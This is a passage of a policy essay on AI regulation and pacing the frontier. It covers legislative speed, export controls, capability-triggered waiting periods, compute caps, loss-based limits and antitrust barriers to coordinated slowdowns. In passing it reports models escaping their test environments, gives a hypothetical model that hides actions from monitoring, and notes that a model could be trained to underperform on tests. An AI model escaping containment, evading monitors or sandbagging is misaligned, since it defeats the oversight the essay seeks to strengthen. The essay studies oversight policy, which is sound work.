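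Suppose legislators can pass either a hurried law at SB 53's speed or a more careful one at New York's, and suppose a late law is worth nothing. With Legg's forecast and a constant monthly rate of arrival, the hurried law has a 35 percent chance of being in time and the careful one 16 percent. The careful law is better only if it would do more than about 2.2 times as much good. With Erdil's forecast, both laws have at least an 80 percent chance, so the careful one is better if it would do 25 percent more good. Much of the dispute over haste is therefore about timelines. The rest is about how much an extra ten months improves a law, and New York's experience is not encouraging, since most of the changes there lowered fines and removed duties.

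How quickly a legislature should act can also differ from clause to clause. The case for quickly passing a duty to report serious incidents is strong on almost any forecast, because the duty needs little preparation and a legislature can easily repeal it if the reports turn out to be useless. Detailed standards for what counts as a safe model are harder to get right, and a poor one could give a dangerous model official approval. Permanent preemption is the worst thing to rush, since it adds no protection by itself and would make other mistakes harder to fix.

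## Can governments gain time?

A government that expects a new statute to come too late can use powers it already has, write laws that take effect only when AI reaches a certain level, or try to slow AI development. Companies can also slow down individually or, if the law allows it, together.

| Route | Who can start it | How quickly | Whom or what it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
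| Executive order | The president | Days or weeks | Federal agencies, and companies that volunteer | A company can decline |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | A day | Foreign access to a particular model | The company may get no hearing |
| Capability trigger | Congress or a state legislature | Slow to enact, then immediate | Any developer whose model passes the test | A poor test, or a company that games it |
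| Agency rule | An agency with power under a statute | Months to years | Every company the statute covers | A court can strike it down |
| Company delay | One company | Immediately | That company, for as long as it chooses | Competitors carry on |
| Agreement among companies | The companies, probably with government help | Weeks, if it is lawful | The companies that join | Antitrust law |

### What the Trump administration did in 2026

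Before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the administration had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security and concentrated on overriding state laws, according to Bullock. Afterwards, senior officials considered licensing frontier models the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines. But President Trump's June order called only for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to evaluate how well new models can carry out cyberattacks.

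The president did not need Congress for this, and the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost any other organization. But a company can decline to take part, and a test of hacking skills won't show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Officials had been making requests, but on June 12 the Commerce Department issued an order, using export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone because a company can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a public chatbot.

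Bullock writes that the order apparently surprised even the government. Officials relied on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and may not have covered it, and they gave Anthropic "no due process". Due process usually means that a company learns the case against it, can respond, and gets a decision from someone neutral. Export law provides little of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the usual rules on public notice and the ordinary route to judicial review, though a company can still bring constitutional claims.

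Bullock says whether the order was wise depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was, and accounts of that differ. His criticism holds even if the danger was real, because the order used a power designed for another purpose and poorly suited to this one. A ban based on nationality does not stop an American criminal from using a dangerous model, or a company's American staff from using it in their research. In the officials' defense, they had no better power that worked as fast, and only Congress could have given them one.

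By August, after models from two companies had escaped their test environments, the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that it did not publish. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, while technology companies offered ideas to keep their federal contracts. Those contracts give officials some leverage over companies that no law compels to cooperate, but less over a developer that sells little to the government. Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but a weaker case for hiding what companies have agreed to do if a model fails.

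The White House later issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord advocates steps similar to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. He also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The accord and the hotline both took far less time than a statute, but neither gives American officials a rule they can enforce against a developer.

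### A trigger clause, from test result to penalty

Legislators who cannot predict when a capability will arrive can pass requirements now that take effect once a test shows a model has it. The state frontier laws already use a simple trigger, 10^26 computing operations. Computing is fairly easy to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in what they can do, which a capability test would measure directly.

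Amodei proposes a trigger of this kind to limit recursive self-improvement. A company that trains a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Suppose Congress enacts a 60-day version that defines "significantly greater" as scoring, on a test run by a licensed evaluator, at least five points higher than the best model the company already uses for research. That older model scored 170. All the figures here are invented except the 60 days and the fine, which matches the FRONTIER Act's penalty for breaking a suspension order.

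| Day | What happens | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends | The company notifies the agency and may not use the model to improve other models |
| 10 | The evaluator reports a score of 178 | The gain is eight points, so the wait continues to day 60 |
| 45 | The evaluator finds that the model hides some of its actions from monitoring | The agency extends the wait to day 150 and gives written reasons |
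| 55 | The company requests a hearing | The wait continues during the hearing |
| 70 | The company uses the model for five days to help design its successor | A fine of $10 million a day, or $50 million |

The restriction begins on day 0 because otherwise the company could use the model freely while the evaluator was still testing it. If the model had scored 173, the restriction would have ended on day 10.

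Most of the difficulty is in the definitions. If the test is accurate only to within four points, a measured gain of three could be a real gain of seven. Legislators have to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. They could, for example, require the wait unless the evaluator is confident that the gain is below five. A company could also avoid the trigger by improving its model in small steps, since three updates of four points each would add 12 points without a wait. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period.

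They would also have to define which research counts as improving future models. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models for routine work, such as writing code to filter training data. A ban that covered all such work would stop ordinary engineering, but companies could get around a narrower ban by relabeling their research.

### Agencies that update the rules, and laws that expire

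Congress can also set a goal and delegate the details to an agency. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of developers' safety documents. It would also have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing body. The European Commission can similarly change the computing threshold in the AI Act without a new statute.

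Delegating to an agency rarely produces the first rule sooner. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. It can skip those steps for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret that exception narrowly. Delegation saves time later, when the technology changes, because the agency can revise a rule without needing 60 votes in the Senate.

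The Supreme Court has also made delegation to agencies riskier. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Bullock therefore wants Congress to spell out what happens when a developer ignores an auditor, rather than rely on CAISI to fill the gap with a regulation.

An expiry date, or sunset, makes it easier to pass a law on weak evidence, because a mistaken law ends unless legislators vote to keep it. But a sunset can also let a useful law lapse because of a dispute about something else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the next month for only a short period. Roll Call reports that a long renewal stalled partly because of political objections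 to the government's cybersecurity agency.

The Patriot Act had the opposite problem. The section used to justify the bulk collection of phone records was originally due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it.

Sunsets therefore suit emergency powers and bans on state laws better than they suit incident reporting. Congress can debate and re-pass a power or ban that expires by accident, but officials may miss an important report if incident reporting lapses. A three-year safety law that took effect in January 2028 would expire in January 2031, within the period when Shane Legg expects full AGI.

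### How six weeks can become three days

Amodei argued in September that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior by studying them. Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more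 than a few months apart. He said no safety or security incident had prompted it.

The AI Futures Project then estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

The rest of the delay disappears because research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff and its existing models can still test new methods in small experiments and find more efficient ways to train. The January run will therefore probably start with better methods than a November run would have and produce a stronger model, which makes up for some of the lost time.

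Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also covers only the delayed start of the run. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, which could slow its research further.

The delay can be worthwhile even if it saves only three days. If Anthropic makes the new model much harder to steal, that protection lasts as long as the model does. But three days do not give a legislature enough time to act. In New York, 22 months passed between a proposal and its duties taking effect.

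### What longer waits and computing caps would add

Anthropic also promised a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. Lifland estimated how long such waits would delay two AI Futures Project milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of capping the share of a company's computing used to make AI more capable.

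| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
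| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on computing for capability research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

A 60-day wait can delay a company by more than 60 days because each new generation of models has to wait. The total delay isn't far longer, because researchers continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. A delay of 126 days would provide about a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for. Lifland's figures generously assume that even small improvements trigger a wait, so a company that could avoid the trigger would lose less time.

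The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent because they all come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model.

Under the computing cap, companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and capability research, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing for capability research. A 15 percent cap on that research would require the company to move most of this computing to other work, such as serving customers or safety research. An auditor would not have to judge whether a model was dangerous, which is the main advantage over rules that block unsafe models. But the auditor would have to catch capability research that a company labeled as safety work.

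Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year's slowdown in the United States alone could use up the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. That would preserve some of the lead, though nobody knows how much. Lifland thinks a slowdown long enough to make superintelligence safe would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants coordination with China but rejects a full pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

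### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity measure

OpenAI has proposed limiting AI's capabilities instead of imposing waiting times. On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under the proposal, developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

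The suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on November 22. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word fragment that actually comes next. The standard calculation is:

Loss = average of −ln *p*

Perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments, and lower perplexity is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of about 2.7. When the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1, OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems. Small drops in perplexity can therefore accompany large gains in ability.

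Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. A company knows a model's loss before it begins the later stages of training, so it could stop early.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on December 4 and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" but raises three objections to using it as a limit.

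His main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. The scores come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
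| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. A limit based on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but its ability stays the same. His third is that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

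The companies' numbers also can't be compared, because each company tests its models on its own private code. An outside body could partly fix this by keeping a secret test text and measuring the loss of each company's models on it. It would need to measure loss per character, because companies divide text into fragments differently. This test would still leave out reinforcement learning.

The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is a convincing reason not to use loss alone, even though outsiders can't check Anthropic's index. Pachocki's plan allows other measurements, so Kaplan's objections count less against the proposal as a whole. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Companies could manipulate those measures too, for example by training a model to do badly on a test, so who runs the tests matters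 as much as which measures are used.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Anthropic can delay its own model without breaking antitrust law, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay theirs, customers could argue that competitors had conspired to withhold better products. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Four AI companies already face a lawsuit alleging a coordinated slowdown.

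A safety motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense, holding that parties to an agreement cannot justify it by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they said they had to slow down together because competition made AI unsafe.

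But not all cooperation is risky. Competitors in many industries write technical safety standards together, and AI companies could probably share test methods or warnings about attacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether current law can distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from an illegal agreement, or whether slowing the release of new capabilities needs special protection. Pachocki's common limits fall between narrow safety cooperation and an agreement to slow releases. Each company could adopt them on its own, but a court might find an agreement if their executives negotiated the numbers together.

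Companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026, before the September debate on AI safety made it more important. That exemption would protect the companies only if it stayed in the bill and became law.

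The president may already have another option in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using Section 708 could be quicker than creating a new antitrust exemption, but an administration that dismisses coordinated slowing as "moat-digging" is unlikely to do so.

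A law requiring every developer to slow down would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves. If Congress prefers an antitrust exemption, it could require officials to attend the companies' meetings, publish any limits the companies adopt, and bar discussion of prices or customers. Without such conditions, companies could use safety talks to divide the market.

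### Who sets the timetable?

Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". The leading companies would keep their best models, decide how fast anyone else should advance, and help choose the outsiders who check them. He notes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours.

The details of the companies' promises support part of this charge. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic promised a wait of 14 days and called it an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. If legislators accept these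 promises instead of passing laws, the companies will decide how much time the public gets.

Investors did not seem to expect the promises to cost Anthropic much. Its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's announcement, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post. One day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or may think a careful reputation attracts customers.

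The argument for voluntary pacing is that legislation takes too long, while a company can act without a vote, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run. In June, Anthropic's chief executive compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The Senate talks support his point. In September, Gold called the senators' bill the most likely vehicle for action in 2026, but the talks stalled less than three weeks later.

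This reply is only partly true. The Commerce Department's order on Fable took effect immediately, so the government can restrict access to a particular model about as quickly as a company can. But it has no comparable power to slow research inside a company, so voluntary pacing is probably the fastest option there.

Amodei wants legislation as well as pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting a federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas", and as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. He also wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. That power is stronger than the one in Anthropic's leaked October bill, which would have required officials to go to court to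 block a model. Congressional offices could check whether Anthropic's position has changed by asking it for a revised bill.

States could make some of these promises binding without waiting for Congress. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Anthropic put its 14-day wait into its framework, the state attorney general could seek a penalty if the company broke it. Anthropic could still shorten or drop the wait, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty would be small for a frontier developer, so the main benefit would be that Anthropic could not legally abandon its promise in secret.
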